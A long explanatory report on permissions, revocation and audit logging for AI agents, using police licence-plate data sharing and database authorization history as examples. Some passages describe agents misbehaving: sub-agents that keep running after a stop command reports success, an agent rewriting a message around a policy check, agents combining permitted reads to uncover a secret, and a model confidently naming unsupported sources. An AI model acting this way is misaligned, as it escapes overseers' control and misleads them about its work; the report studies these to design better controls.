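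Xu found no single smallest grant for about 30–33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's cloud services, and for 3.2% of tasks on Google's. Xu generated the tasks from the companies' own lists, so real agents may face this problem more or less often. In 99% of 1,708 choices, six leading models picked a grant that could not be narrowed and still cover the task. But in 22.1%, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk, such as the number of operations that could change data.

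### What tight limits cost

Noyan's study gives the clearest figures on the errors software makes when predicting which permissions a task needs. It used 600 written tasks from an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks to predict the permissions from each task's description, then tested it on the other 100.

Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of the possible access, weighted by risk. Adding the task-by-task choice raised the reduction to 84.4%, but 21 of the 100 test tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, withheld needed permissions in only 11 tasks but granted unnecessary ones in 42, compared with 23 for the small model at the same settings.

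Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for real use that fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a needed permission and that at least 90% of the permissions granted should be correct. Neither model met it at any setting. The 84.4% also includes permissions that the software removed by mistake, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. These figures are rough because they come from only 100 invented tasks, but they measure how often tasks lose permissions they need, which the broker's simulation left out.

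Some access needs only become clear during the work. The sub-agent looking for the van may read in the case file that the thieves switched to a second car. Its token covers one plate, and attenuation prevents it from adding another, so it has to ask someone with wider access. Surapani and colleagues favour granting access at that moment, when the system knows which action the agent wants to take. Software could approve the search for the second car if its plate appears in the open case file. Other requests will need a person's approval.

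People who see too many of these requests start approving them without reading them. They may also choose an option to remember their approval, which turns a narrow grant back into a standing one. Surapani and colleagues recommend reserving such requests for payments, deletions, external messages and similar actions. Each request should show the exact action the agent proposes and which sources influenced it, and let the person narrow the request as well as accept or refuse it. Xu would also show the approver any alternative grants that would be enough for the task.

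A token can't establish why an agent wants access, but an approver can at least ask. The city could add `purpose == "stolen vehicle"` to a token and refuse requests with any other stated purpose. But the agent or officer making the request also writes the stated purpose, so this has the same weakness as the reasons in Flock's logs. Confirmation from the case system is better evidence because it doesn't come from the requester, though it proves only that a case exists.

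### Permitted reads that reveal a secret together

Surapani and colleagues treat most reading as low-risk, but several individually harmless reads can together reveal something the reader wasn't meant to learn. Database researchers have known about this for decades. Suppose a personnel database withholds individual salaries but gives totals for groups. One permitted query shows that the ten people in an office earn $620,000 between them, and another shows that the nine who joined before 2020 earn $565,000. Subtracting one total from the other reveals that the tenth person earns $55,000.

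Agents make this easier because much of their job is combining sources. The county might withhold a witness's name from a case file but leave in the time she drove to the police station. The city's cameras record which cars pass the station and when, and the motor vehicle register lists the cars' owners. An orchestrating agent could send a sub-agent to each source, with a token for only that source, and combine their answers to identify the witness. Each sub-agent would have stayed within its scope.

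The attenuation rule doesn't prevent this. If the sub-agents' scopes are A, B and C, each is a subset of the user's scope, S, and so is their union:

A ∪ B ∪ C ⊆ S

The user could have made every one of these requests. The rule limits which records an agent can read, but an agent can still work out the witness's identity by combining permitted records, even though no single one contains it. Splitting the job among agents with narrower access keeps each of them from doing this alone, but the agent that collects their answers still can.

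One response is to forbid certain combinations of permissions. Noyan tested bans drawn from the invented company's policy. Such a ban might stop an agent from both reading sensitive data and sending it outside the company. When the task-by-task software was unavailable, the bans removed 11.5–13.6% of the risk-weighted access in three departments, but they also blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Noyan concludes that such bans need more detailed permissions and should apply while the agent is working. The system could then let an agent read customer records and send email in the same job, but block an email if the agent had already read sensitive data.

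That would help keep a secret inside the organization, but the orchestrating agent would still know the witness's name. To prevent that, the system would have to track what each answer reveals when combined with the others. Surapani and colleagues list several directions for research on this, including labels that follow data from one tool to the next, human approval for sensitive conclusions, and limits on the number of queries. The methods that protect statistical databases, such as adding small random errors to totals, are hard to apply to an agent that reads emails, maps and case notes.

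A query limit is the simplest of these for the city to apply. The city could allow each agency only a few searches per plate each month, counted across all the agency's tokens. That would make it harder to build a record of someone's movements. But the city can count only searches of its own records, and the agent may already have read about the rest of that person's movements in the county's files or another city's camera records.

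## Withdrawing access

A query limit can slow a partner that misuses its access, but the city may eventually want to end that access. Revocation withdraws a grant and any access the recipient has passed on from it. If the county hasn't given anyone else access, the city only has to close one account. If it has, the city must also work out which later grants depended on the county's and stop any software still using them.

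### Removing a grant from the middle of a chain

Griffiths and Wade (1976), in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, addressed this problem for System R, an IBM research database. Someone who created a table could let others read it, and could also let them pass that right on. Under their rule, revoking a grant leaves the system as it would have been if the grant had never been made.

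Suppose A owns a table, and every grant of the right to read it includes permission to pass the right on:

| Time | Grant |
|---|---|
| 10 | A to B |
| 15 | A to C |
| 20 | B to D |
| 22 | D to E |
| 25 | C to D |

When A later revokes B's right, the system works down the chain:

1. It deletes A's grant to B. B has no other source, so it also deletes B's grant to D.
2. D still has the grant that C made at time 25, so D can go on reading the table.
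3. D admitted E at time 22, when D's only right came from B. Without B, D could not have made that grant, so the system deletes it.

E loses access even though D, who admitted E, still has it. D can let E back in with a new grant.

The times of the grants matter because people can grant rights in a circle. Suppose A admits B, B admits F, and F then grants the same right back to B. When A revokes B's right, the system finds the earliest grant that B still has and deletes every grant B made before then. B's grant to F is older than F's grant to B, so the system deletes it, and then deletes F's grant to B as well. If the system checked only whether each of them still had a grant from somebody, A could never remove them, because B and F would each have a grant from the other.

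In 1978, Ronald Fagin showed that the original system could deny people rights they should have, because it kept only the earliest grant when one person granted another the same right twice. For example, suppose D repeats its grant to E at time 30, after C has admitted D. C's authority alone could support the second grant, but the system would have ignored it as a duplicate, so E would still lose access. Fagin published a corrected version that keeps both grants, and he proved that it is correct.

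The result can also depend on events the owner doesn't know about. If C had admitted D at time 18 instead of 25, E would have kept its access, because D would already have had another source when it admitted E. Griffiths and Wade therefore let people label a grant. If A, B and D all use the same label, revoking B's right also removes E's labelled grant, whatever other sources D has.

Removing all access further down the chain can disrupt legitimate work. Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997), in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, give the example of someone who changes jobs and no longer needs access, while the colleagues they admitted may still need theirs. Bertino and colleagues propose making A the grantor of D's right instead, so that both D and E keep their access. This makes it look as if A made the original grant, so the system should notify A or log the original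 grantor.

Bertino and colleagues also add explicit denials, which override any grant. The city could use one to keep the federal office out even if another partner later tried to admit it. A denial can also suspend a partner without deleting its grants, which take effect again when the denial is lifted. Suspending a partner doesn't automatically suspend anyone it has already admitted.

All these methods work only on grants that the database has recorded, so they don't reach lent passwords or favours.

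### How long a revoked token keeps working

A service can often check a token's signature and expiry time by itself, without contacting the server that issued the token. This is fast, but the service won't find out that the issuer has revoked it. The number of calls an agent can still make is:

calls = calls per second × seconds until the service stops accepting the token

Suppose the county's agent makes five searches a second:

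| Method | Longest delay | Searches in that time | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | 60 minutes | 18,000 | One new token an hour |
| One-minute token | 1 minute | 300 | 60 new tokens an hour |
| List of revoked tokens, fetched every five minutes | 5 minutes | 1,500 | 12 downloads an hour for each service |
| Check with the issuer at every use | Almost none | Only those already under way | 18,000 checks an hour |

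If the county revokes the token at a random moment, the delay for each of the first three methods averages half the maximum, which may still be too long. At five searches a second, the agent could look up ten thousand plates in about 33 minutes, well before a new one-hour token expired.

A short token lifetime revokes access only if the issuer refuses to renew the token. It also makes the agent depend on the issuer, since an agent with one-minute tokens would stop working if the issuer were down for more than a minute. A service that checks a token every time it is used must also choose, during an outage, between refusing everyone and accepting tokens that may no longer be valid.

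*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes the delay of an online check as acceptable in most cases. It also describes a method where each token refers to the one it came from, and the service follows these references, checking each token back to the first. Revoking any token then disables every token derived from it, but longer chains take longer to check. If each check took 20 milliseconds, a chain of four tokens would take 80.

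That is still short compared with the hundreds of milliseconds or more that a language model usually needs to respond. The broker that Dantuluri and Sundi tested was much faster, but their figure doesn't include network delay. The broker also refuses any token made from a revoked one. This matters because cancelling a token doesn't necessarily cancel others that an agent obtained with it.

In 1976, Griffiths and Wade also had to choose how often to check a user's rights. People used tables constantly and revoked rights rarely, so checking every action seemed wasteful. System R looked up a user's rights to a table once in each transaction, a group of commands that the database treats as a unit, and a revocation took effect only after the transaction ended. That delay is reasonable for a short transaction. But if an agent checked its permissions only once per job, an overnight search could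 continue until morning even after its access was revoked.

The city could combine the methods by accepting a one-minute token for searches of a single plate, where a few extra answers do limited harm, and checking with the issuer before allowing an export.

### Agents that keep running

Reid and colleagues argue that a change of permissions during a task must interrupt the agents working on it. They also note that if someone stops a supervising agent but not the sub-agents it has launched, the sub-agents may continue unnoticed, with nobody in charge of them. They recommend that a supervisor pass the shutdown signal to its sub-agents, and that every agent have a time limit in case the signal doesn't arrive. Limits on the number of agents and their use of resources would reduce the damage from any that keep running.

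A stop command may report success and still fail. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. In Claude Code, the command for stopping a task reported success and removed the task from the agent's list, but the underlying process kept running. Codex CLI did stop the right process. Sub-agents also inherited their parents' permissions. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside its assigned workspace if and only if its parent could. A sub-agent left running may therefore have as much access as the agent someone thought they had stopped.

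Agents can also leave work with other services. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why three reassuring signs are not enough:

- **The platform acknowledges a cancellation.** Both MCP and the Agent2Agent protocol treat cancellation as a request, so the work may continue.
- **The agent's program exits.** A job it has already placed in another service's queue may still run.
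- **The issuer revokes the token.** Tokens derived from it may still work, and a service may complete a request it has already accepted.

Suppose the county's agent schedules a search for midnight and the county revokes its access at 11 p.m. All three signs could appear before midnight, and the search could still run. Zhu and Wang propose placing a barrier at each service that can carry out a protected action. The barrier refuses any new action that relies on the revoked grant, and the service accounts for the actions it accepted earlier. If a service can't provide this evidence, the system reports that the outcome is unknown instead of assuming that the shutdown worked.

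A small-scale test of this approach used no real outside services. In three runs without barriers, an action scheduled earlier went through. In four runs with barriers, including one after a restart, the system rejected it. The approach depends on every relevant service taking part, which the county may not be able to arrange.

Shared agents create a problem like D's in the earlier example. Suppose the county and a neighbouring county both authorize the same search agent, and the first county withdraws. Shutting down the agent would interrupt the neighbour's work, but leaving it unchanged could let it finish the first county's searches. Zhu and Wang would let a task continue only if the remaining county's permission is enough by itself, and would record the change of authority before the task continued.

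*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, describes a further risk of restoring an agent from a saved state. The agent may repeat an old request in slightly different words, and if the service treats it as new, an approval for one payment could lead to two.

Owners also have to decide when to revoke an agent's access. Surapani and colleagues list several triggers besides a stolen credential, including the end of a task, a change of model, corrupted memory and unusual patterns of calls. They distinguish suspending an agent from retiring it, and keep its records in both cases. They would also require new approval when an agent gains a tool, because its access has grown even if its code hasn't changed. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes recording how long each revocation takes to reach the running agents, and bringing in a person if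 that time exceeds a set limit.

### Washington's driver records

Washington state has tried for years to withdraw immigration officers' access to its driver records, but has repeatedly closed one route while leaving another open. The records belong to the state's Department of Licensing, which issues driver's licences regardless of immigration status.

In 2018 *The Seattle Times* revealed that department staff were emailing licence applications and photographs to immigration officers. *Roadside Assist* (2026), from the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, later estimated that staff released data on up to 900 people between May 2018 and January 2019. ICE's deportation branch had also searched the department's database directly more than 100,000 times from 2016 to 2018. The department stopped the emails unless officers had a judge's warrant, ended four federal contracts for the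 database and banned its use for immigration enforcement.

In July 2025 the television station King 5 reported that federal agents were using the database for immigration enforcement again. The department denied this, then said the next day that ICE had lied about its searches. On 27 August it closed the database accounts of two ICE branches, Enforcement and Removal Operations (which carries out deportations) and Homeland Security Investigations. But federal agents could still get the same records through Nlets, a non-profit network that carries messages between police databases.

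Nlets is a switchboard and doesn't hold the driver records itself. A licence plate query works like this:

1. An agent enters the plate number. The query includes an originating agency identifier (ORI), a nine-character code for the agency making the request, and a message key, a short code for the type of information requested. `RQ`, for example, asks for a vehicle's registration.
2. Nlets checks that the agency may use the network and forwards the query to the state.
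3. In Washington, the query passes through ACCESS, a system run by the State Patrol, to the Department of Licensing's records.
4. The state's computers return the owner's details automatically. The whole exchange takes a second or two.

The state can block an ORI or limit which message keys it answers. Neither code shows why the agent wants the information, so a search for a smuggler and a search for a person who has overstayed a visa may look the same.

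On 19 November 2025, after pressure from members of Congress, the state blocked ICE at Nlets. State officials said this ended ICE's access, according to The Spokesman-Review. But in December the State Patrol told the researchers in writing that it had blocked only ICE's deportation branch. Homeland Security Investigations and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, still had access.

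Federal agencies queried Washington's driver records through Nlets 2,671,776 times from January to November 2025, about 8,000 times a day. Many of these queries were lawful, including checks of travellers' documents at the Canadian border. The researchers confirmed nine cases in which an immigration arrest followed a search, and at least seven of those arrests were civil rather than criminal enforcement. Nobody knows how many of the other queries had the same purpose.

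Eight of the nine searches came from a CBP identifier, and the ninth came from an ICE identifier three days before the November block. So blocking the deportation branch earlier would have stopped at most one of them. For an arrest on 20 September, ICE recorded that its Seattle deportation office ran the plate search, but the State Patrol logged the search under a CBP identifier. ICE still had access then, so its officers weren't evading a block. But the two agencies were working in joint teams, and either could look up a plate for both.

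### Why Washington left the border route open

The Department of Licensing warned that a sudden cut-off could leave travellers stuck in Canada. Some people cross the border with the department's enhanced driver's licences instead of a passport, and CBP checks these licences through Nlets.

The concern was reasonable, but addressing it didn't require giving CBP every driver's record. The researchers suggest a new message key that would return only records of enhanced licences. Undocumented residents, whom the state was trying to protect, can't get those licences, so border officers could check enhanced licences without access to those residents' records. Nlets already has 68 message keys, some for tasks as specialised as checking who owns a snowmobile. The researchers see cost and convenience as the only obstacles to adding another.

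New York went further under a 2019 law, blocking the ORIs of both ICE and CBP, which need a court order or a judge's warrant to get driver data. It also warned other police agencies that they would lose access if they shared the data with either. The warning covers data shared as a favour, which blocking an ORI can't prevent, but the state still has to find out about the sharing. The federal government briefly barred New Yorkers from applying to its trusted traveller programmes, but lifted the ban after admitting in court that it had made false statements about the law's effects. New York's enhanced licences have continued to work.

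In a letter to governors, Democratic members of Congress (2025) proposed a compromise in which states would block automatic access and have their staff review requests from the blocked agencies. Federal agents could still obtain records for serious criminal cases, but more slowly than through automatic access.

### What has happened since January 2026

The state denied breaking the law and said it was reviewing CBP's use of Nlets, according to Axios' *Driver data used for immigration arrests, UW reveals* (2026). The University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Research Update* (2026) reports that the researchers had verified six more cases by late January.

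By July the state had blocked all of ICE, including Homeland Security Investigations, and suspended some of CBP's access. OPB's *Washington has blocked over 100,000 federal attempts to access license plate data* (2026) gives the governor's count of refused queries since mid-November: 28,539 from ICE, 30,290 from Homeland Security Investigations and 49,291 from CBP. The blocks were working at the switchboard, but these figures don't measure how many searches the state prevented, since an agent whose query failed could try another way. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights found that after the state restricted some ORIs, agents submitted queries under different ones.

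The number of known cases continued to rise. In July, Guzman (2026) reported 58 arrests in *UW report says Washington driver data was used in 58 immigration arrests*. The total reached 86 by 3 August (University of Washington Center for Human Rights, 2026) and 213 in a September update (University of Washington Center for Human Rights, 2026). In October, OPB's *New UW report shows how feds gather Washington driver data* (2026) reported 356 detentions and arrests for 2026 alone. Some of this increase may come from researchers obtaining and checking more records, so it isn't a reliable measure of how quickly arrests were rising. It does show that agents could still get the data after several rounds of restrictions.

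In December 2026 Governor Bob Ferguson ordered the State Patrol to block more than 1,000 CBP accounts. According to KIRO 7's *Washington Gov. Bob Ferguson restricts CBP access to state driver data* (2026), police agencies will need a judge's warrant or a court order to use the records for civil immigration enforcement. CBP keeps access for border security, airport operations and some traveller programmes, and members of the public can report suspected misuse online. This is much closer to New York's approach, and it is too early to judge the results. Officers at the border or an airport could still use the remaining accounts to run searches on behalf of colleagues elsewhere.

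### What revocation cannot undo

Withdrawing access works best on data that stays with its owner. System R let users create views, which are saved queries that show live data from a table. If a user built a view on someone else's table and later lost the right to read that table, the system deleted the view and any access to it that the user had given others. A city that lets partners see its sightings only through views can therefore cut off everyone who relies on those views. Griffiths and Wade deliberately left copying out of their design, because a user who can read a table can also save its contents elsewhere.

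In Washington, the only useful information in a query may be a name. *Stopping the DMV-to-DHS Data Pipeline* (Marcos, 2026) describes agents who look up a passing car's owner, check the name against immigration databases and make an arrest, sometimes within minutes. In one of the nine original cases, an agent ran the plate at 7:55 a.m. and officers detained the driver at about 8:30. Closing the account that afternoon would not have helped him or removed the result from ICE's arrest record, which Washington has no power to edit.

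The city can require the county to delete copied sightings when their agreement ends. Zhou and Zhang point out that data an agent has already stored needs its own controls on later use and release. Conclusions are harder to remove. Suppose the county's assistant notices from a month of sightings that a driver parks near a warehouse every night, and writes in a case file that he works there. Deleting the sightings would not remove that sentence. *Always-On Agents* found almost no work on undoing what an agent has stored after the permission for it ends. The county could search its files for notes that cite the city's cameras, but it would miss any conclusion an analyst or agent recorded without a source.

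## Recording who used whose access

When a conclusion has no cited source, the database search behind it is easier to trace than the conclusion itself, but only if the database recorded the search at the time and the record includes more than the account that logged in.

### What a record has to contain

Suppose the county's analyst asks the assistant where the stolen van has been. The orchestrating agent passes the job to a search agent, which queries the city's database. The city's log could contain either of these entries:

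| | Complete entry | Entry with only the last account |
|---|---|---|
| Original requester | Analyst 27, county sheriff's office | |
| Intermediaries | Orchestrating agent, then search agent | County account |
| Grant relied on | City–county agreement; token for one plate until 6 p.m. | |
| Purpose | Stolen vehicle, case 26-1140 | |
| Action | Search for plate 7ABC123, past 24 hours | Search for plate 7ABC123, past 24 hours |
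| Result | Two sightings, sent to analyst 27 | |
| Time | 4 December 2026, 14:05:09 | 4 December 2026, 14:05:09 |

The second entry is accurate, but the city can't use it to answer these questions:

- Did a person ask for this search, and if so, who?
- Did an agent run it, and which one?
- Did the token cover this plate at this time?
- Which investigation was it for?
- Did the search find the van, and who received the answer?

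Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Agents* that if every relevant entry lacks a field that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the log whether anyone broke the rule. Collecting more entries without that field would not help. For example, if the city allows searches only for stolen vehicles, a log that doesn't record the purpose of each search can't show whether the county complied.

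The log should also include failed attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval for the new version. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent was following the policy or working around it.

A complete entry can still be false, because a federal contact behind the request appears in it only if the analyst enters that person's name. Recording results also has a drawback, since a log that lists the sightings is another copy of them. The city could record only the number of sightings each search returned, which would at least show whether the searcher learned anything.

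### Flock's two audit reports

Flock gives each police customer two monthly reports. The Organization Audit lists searches by the agency's own officers, and the Network Audit lists searches of the agency's cameras by outsiders. When the University of Washington Center for Human Rights studied them in 2025, both reports had fields for the user, the agency, the date, the period searched, the number of networks and cameras, the plate, the reason and the case number.

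Neither report includes results. The Organization Audit gives only the number of networks an officer searched, not their names, so a department can't use it to find out whose cameras its officers looked at. A separate event log records changes to settings, but only some agencies can export it, according to *How to Request Audit Logs*, a guide from Have I Been Flocked?, a website that publishes these records.

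The reasons officers enter for searches are often too short to be useful. Stop Flock's *Virginia Police Search Vehicle Surveillance Data 24/7. 'Why?' Isn't Always Clear* summarizes a newsroom's analysis of 200,000 searches from July to October 2025. Officers typed reasons such as "CJ", "inv" and "T", and for more than 1,800 searches the only reason was some version of "suspicious".

But a candid reason can reveal a lot. In the Texas abortion search, the reason the officer typed described the case more accurately than the sheriff's later explanation that police were worried about the woman's safety. Stanley (2025), in *Flock Can Share Driver-Surveillance Data Even When Police Departments Opt Out*, reports that the case documents described a "death investigation" and did not mention any concern for her safety.

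In December 2025 Flock began requiring officers to choose an offence type from a menu. It also removed the officer's name, the plate, the vehicle description and the typed reason from Network Audits, and added a unique identifier for each search. Flock Safety (2025) told customers that this would protect officers and active investigations. The concern is reasonable, since a suspect could learn from a published log that police were looking for his car. But the owner of the cameras can no longer see that one officer has searched for the same plate fifty times, or that someone typed "ICE" as the reason for a search. Researchers used typed reasons like this to find the searches run as favours in the Washington and Danville logs.

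### Mountain View

Police policy in Mountain View, California, required the police chief or someone he appointed to approve every agency that could search the city's cameras. The first camera went live on 14 August 2024. On 30 January 2026 the city disclosed that two settings had given access to agencies nobody had approved.

The first was national lookup, which was on for one camera from August to November 2024. City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026) says Flock turned it on without the department's permission or knowledge. Several federal agencies searched the camera's data, including two offices of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. The city knew which agencies had searched but not whether they had obtained any plate data, because Flock had not kept records for that period.

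The second setting, statewide lookup, gave other California agencies access to 29 of the city's 30 cameras until the police turned it off on 5 January 2026. The Mountain View Voice, a local newspaper, found that more than 250 unapproved agencies had run about 600,000 searches between December 2024 and December 2025. The city had approved about 75 agencies. The newspaper couldn't tell what the searches were for because the police had blacked out the reasons before releasing the logs.

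The city says its police found the problem through an audit they began themselves. According to the Voice, a records request it filed the previous July helped prompt that audit. The department had been auditing its system regularly, but had looked mainly at its own officers' searches.

A Flock spokesperson told the Voice that the company valued its relationship with the department and would discuss the concerns with the police chief. The city also says Flock assured it that the company had improved its systems and no longer enabled sharing outside California. Neither response explains why the settings were on. After contacting agencies with similar problems, Berkeley's staff blamed permissive defaults. An event log from August 2024 might show whether anyone changed the settings and, if so, who.

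On 2 February the police chief, Mike Canfield, switched off all 30 cameras until the city council could consider the program. He still thought the cameras helped solve crimes, but he had lost confidence in Flock. San José Spotlight (2026) quotes him as saying that his assurances to residents were "not grounded in the Flock system's actual practice".

The approved agencies included the police department of El Cajon, the city that California's attorney general is suing. Its officers had searched Mountain View's cameras about 7,000 times in a year. Mountain View removed El Cajon after the Voice asked about it.

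### Reports that nobody had opened

In Washington state, Sedro-Woolley told the University of Washington researchers that it had no audit records because it had never run either report. Arlington, Everett, Kent, Medina and Tukwila refused to release their Network Audits, arguing that they had not reviewed the reports and that these were not public records.

City of Kent's *Flock Report 2025 PRR 72224 Response to Appeal* (2025) explains that state law covers records an agency has "prepared, owned, used, or retained", and that Flock generates the Network Audit automatically from other agencies' searches. Under this argument, a city can withhold the report if it never opens it, but may have to release it if it uses it to check on outsiders.

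The refused reports may well have contained federal searches. The Daily Herald's *Records* describes Network Audits from five other cities in the same county as Arlington and Everett. Federal agencies had searched the cameras of four of them hundreds of times between January and June 2025. (Flock says the University of Washington report contains errors, and that the researchers never asked the company for information.)

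Reporters in Virginia had similar trouble getting logs. They asked every police agency in the state that used Flock for a year of records, from June 2024 to June 2025, and received complete responses from only two. WHRO's *One sleepy Virginia town. Nearly 7 million hits on its surveillance network* (2025) gives the figures:

| | Cameras | Outside searches in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Bridgewater (population 6,600) | 5 | 6.9 million |
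| Mecklenburg County | 10 | More than 5.3 million |

More than 4,600 agencies, from every state, had searched Bridgewater's cameras. Few were likely interested in Bridgewater itself, since most of the entries in its log probably come from national searches, many of which would also appear in Mecklenburg County's log. The log still grew by about 19,000 entries a day, far more than a small police department could read.

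For *Virginia surveillance network tapped thousands of times for immigration cases* (2025), WHRO reporters searched both logs for words such as "ICE", "ERO" and "deportee". They found nearly 3,000 immigration searches, about nine in ten of them by police in other states. Immigration searches made up roughly one entry in 4,000. The count misses searches where the officer typed only "inv", and it may include some searches twice.

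Among Virginia agencies, the Warren County Sheriff's Office had run the most immigration searches. A spokesperson confirmed that federal immigration authorities had requested the searches and said the office stopped sharing such data when a new state law took effect on 1 July 2025. That law bans sharing plate data with federal and out-of-state agencies, but it also exempts Network Audits from public disclosure, making it harder for anyone outside the police to check whether agencies obey the ban.

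### Case numbers and automatic checks

Flock will require case numbers by the end of 2026, which should make its records somewhat easier to check. Officers can skip them in an emergency, but Langley (2026) says in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that the system will flag each emergency search for an administrator to review.

The requirement will be a big change for some departments. In Dunwoody, Georgia, officers gave a case number for 1.3% of their searches in January 2025 and 19.9% in December, according to Have I Been Flocked?'s *Data update* (2026). Searches fell by half over the same period. Officers may have run fewer casual searches once they had to account for them, but the figures don't show the cause.

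A supervisor can check a case number against the case file, unlike a reason such as "inv". But EFF points out that an officer can reuse a genuine number for an unrelated search. The offence menu has a similar weakness. The ACLU of Maine describes it as a list of acceptable purposes that officers can choose from, whether or not the choice is accurate.

Flock's Audit Assistance software, introduced in April 2026, looks for unusual search patterns instead of relying on the reason an officer gives for a search. For example, it can flag an officer who searches for one plate under several case numbers. Techlicious (2026) reports that the sheriff of Bibb County, Georgia, credited the software with exposing three deputies accused of tracking people they knew personally. About a third of Flock's customers had turned it on by August, and the rest must do so by the end of the year.

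It is hard to tell how much misuse the software misses. The Record's *Flock tightens privacy controls amid scandals over officer abuse* cites a Washington Post count of at least 50 officers charged with misusing Flock's tools. Flock told a US senator that it keeps no single count of confirmed misuse, according to TechSpot's *Flock is finally requiring police to have a real reason* (2026). The ACLU of Maine says nobody has independently evaluated the software.

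### How soon an audit finds a problem

Most of the known cases of unwanted sharing through Flock were discovered through these logs, so the logs were worth keeping. But the discoveries came late, after the people who ran the searches already had the results, and often because reporters or researchers had asked for the records. Statewide lookup was on in Mountain View for almost 17 months. The Virginia stories appeared in September 2025 and covered searches from as early as June 2024.

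An agency that discovers a problem late can still prevent further searches. The police chief in Charlottesville, Virginia, ended outside agencies' access to the city's system after learning that some departments with access were working with ICE. His officers could no longer search other agencies' cameras either.

A simple automatic check could have found several of these problems within a day by comparing the agencies in each Network Audit with the owner's approved list and reporting any that weren't on it. In Mountain View, it would have reported the first of the 250 unapproved agencies as soon as that agency ran a search. It would also have reported the Border Patrol's searches of the ten Washington departments that hadn't explicitly authorized it. The check doesn't depend on anyone giving an honest reason for a search, and it still works after Flock's December changes because Network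 Audits continue to name the searching agency. It can't detect searches done as favours, because approved agencies run them.

### What agents' logs record

An agent's steps pass through software, so a system can record them without relying on anyone to type a reason. Many systems don't yet do this well. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), services often log an agent's request as if the user had made it, but tokens with an `act` claim can solve this by naming both the user and the agent. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems.

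There are two main ways to record the chain. In the log format from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), each entry lists a task's identifier and the identifier of the task that called it. An investigator can start with the plate search and follow these identifiers back to the analyst's request, unless an entry is missing. *SARC* (2026) instead puts the whole chain in every entry, along with the permissions that applied and the rules the system checked. That makes each entry longer, but an investigator can understand it without finding the others.

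### Showing that nobody has altered the log

A log is weak evidence if the organization under investigation can rewrite it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, address this with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes if the text does. Each entry includes the hash of the one before:

```
Entry 1   search 7ABC123   previous = none
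Entry 2   search 4XYZ789   previous = H(entry 1)
Entry 3   export           previous = H(entry 2)
```

If someone changes the plate in entry 1, that entry's hash no longer matches the copy stored in entry 2. Correcting entry 2 then breaks the link to entry 3, and so on. Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate every hash, so the recorder regularly posts a hash of the latest batch of entries to a public blockchain, where the log's owner can't change it.

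In tests, mostly on artificial data, this method detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry and raised no false alarms. It added about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per entry. Publishing the hashes cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries, so publishing them for a year of outside searches in Bridgewater would cost about $160.

The design also lets an owner encrypt each entry separately and give an auditor the keys to only a few. This might suit police departments better than removing fields from every Network Audit. A city could examine one suspicious search in full and confirm that it was genuine without seeing anyone else's investigations, but only if the agency that held the keys cooperated.

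Hashes can't reveal an action that never reached the log, and they can't guarantee that new entries are accurate once an attacker controls the computer that writes them. *Bounded Agents* deals with missing entries by storing the record before letting an action run. Nian and colleagues found that checking and recording actions in advance added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so the delay is not much of an objection.

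### Connecting an instruction to an action

A genuine and complete log, like a valid token, may not show that the user wanted a particular search. Surapani and colleagues point out that even a signed entry proves only that someone's key was used to approve the job.

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of an agent called OpenClaw, recommends working backwards from each action through the agent's transcript. The investigator then decides whether the user directly requested the action, the agent inferred it from an ambiguous request, the agent started it on its own, or the evidence is insufficient to tell. A search for the van's plate would be a direct request, while a search for a second car in the case file might be an inference. A search prompted by a hostile tip doesn't clearly fit any of the four categories, so the log should also record what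 the agent read before searching.

*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could use such logs to identify an agent's sources. The researchers took 64 cases from an agent working in a simulated bank. In one, the agent had paid an account whose number it found in a bill, and cited its source as "in-3". The researchers withheld the table showing that "in-3" meant the bill.

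Anthropic's Sonnet model found every earlier record that contained the value. In 28 cases, it also needed the missing table to establish which record the agent had cited. The correct response in those cases was that the evidence was insufficient, but Sonnet named a source in 26 of them. Twenty-two of those answers were right, so an investigator who checked only for correct answers would have trusted a guess. Both models in the study gave properly supported answers more often when they had the table, so developers should keep it with the log.

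Finding the cause of a failure is harder. The best automated method in *BLADE* (2026) identified the responsible agent in 66.8% of cases and the exact step in 57.6%. The method could help an investigator decide where to look first, but it is too unreliable to settle who was at fault.

### Joining logs from different organizations

When the county's assistant searches the city's cameras, the city's log contains the search and the county's log contains the analyst's request, so neither log has the whole chain. The University of Washington researchers had to join such logs themselves to trace Yakima County's searches for ICE from its Organization Audit to other agencies' Network Audits. Flock's new search identifiers should make this easier if the same identifier appears in both reports.

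It helped that one company had produced all those logs. Separate systems may use different clocks, formats and names, and the organizations using them can disagree about who acted. ICE and the Washington State Patrol, for example, disagreed about who ran a plate search before one arrest.

*How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) measured how much joined records help. The researchers tried to identify the agent responsible for an incident, first from each protocol's ordinary records and then from records linked across all the agents. They used a score that falls with both missed culprits and false accusations:

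| Protocol | Ordinary records | Linked records |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | 20.0% | 100.0% |
| ANP | 0.0% | 93.9% |
| BCS | 69.0% | 92.6% |

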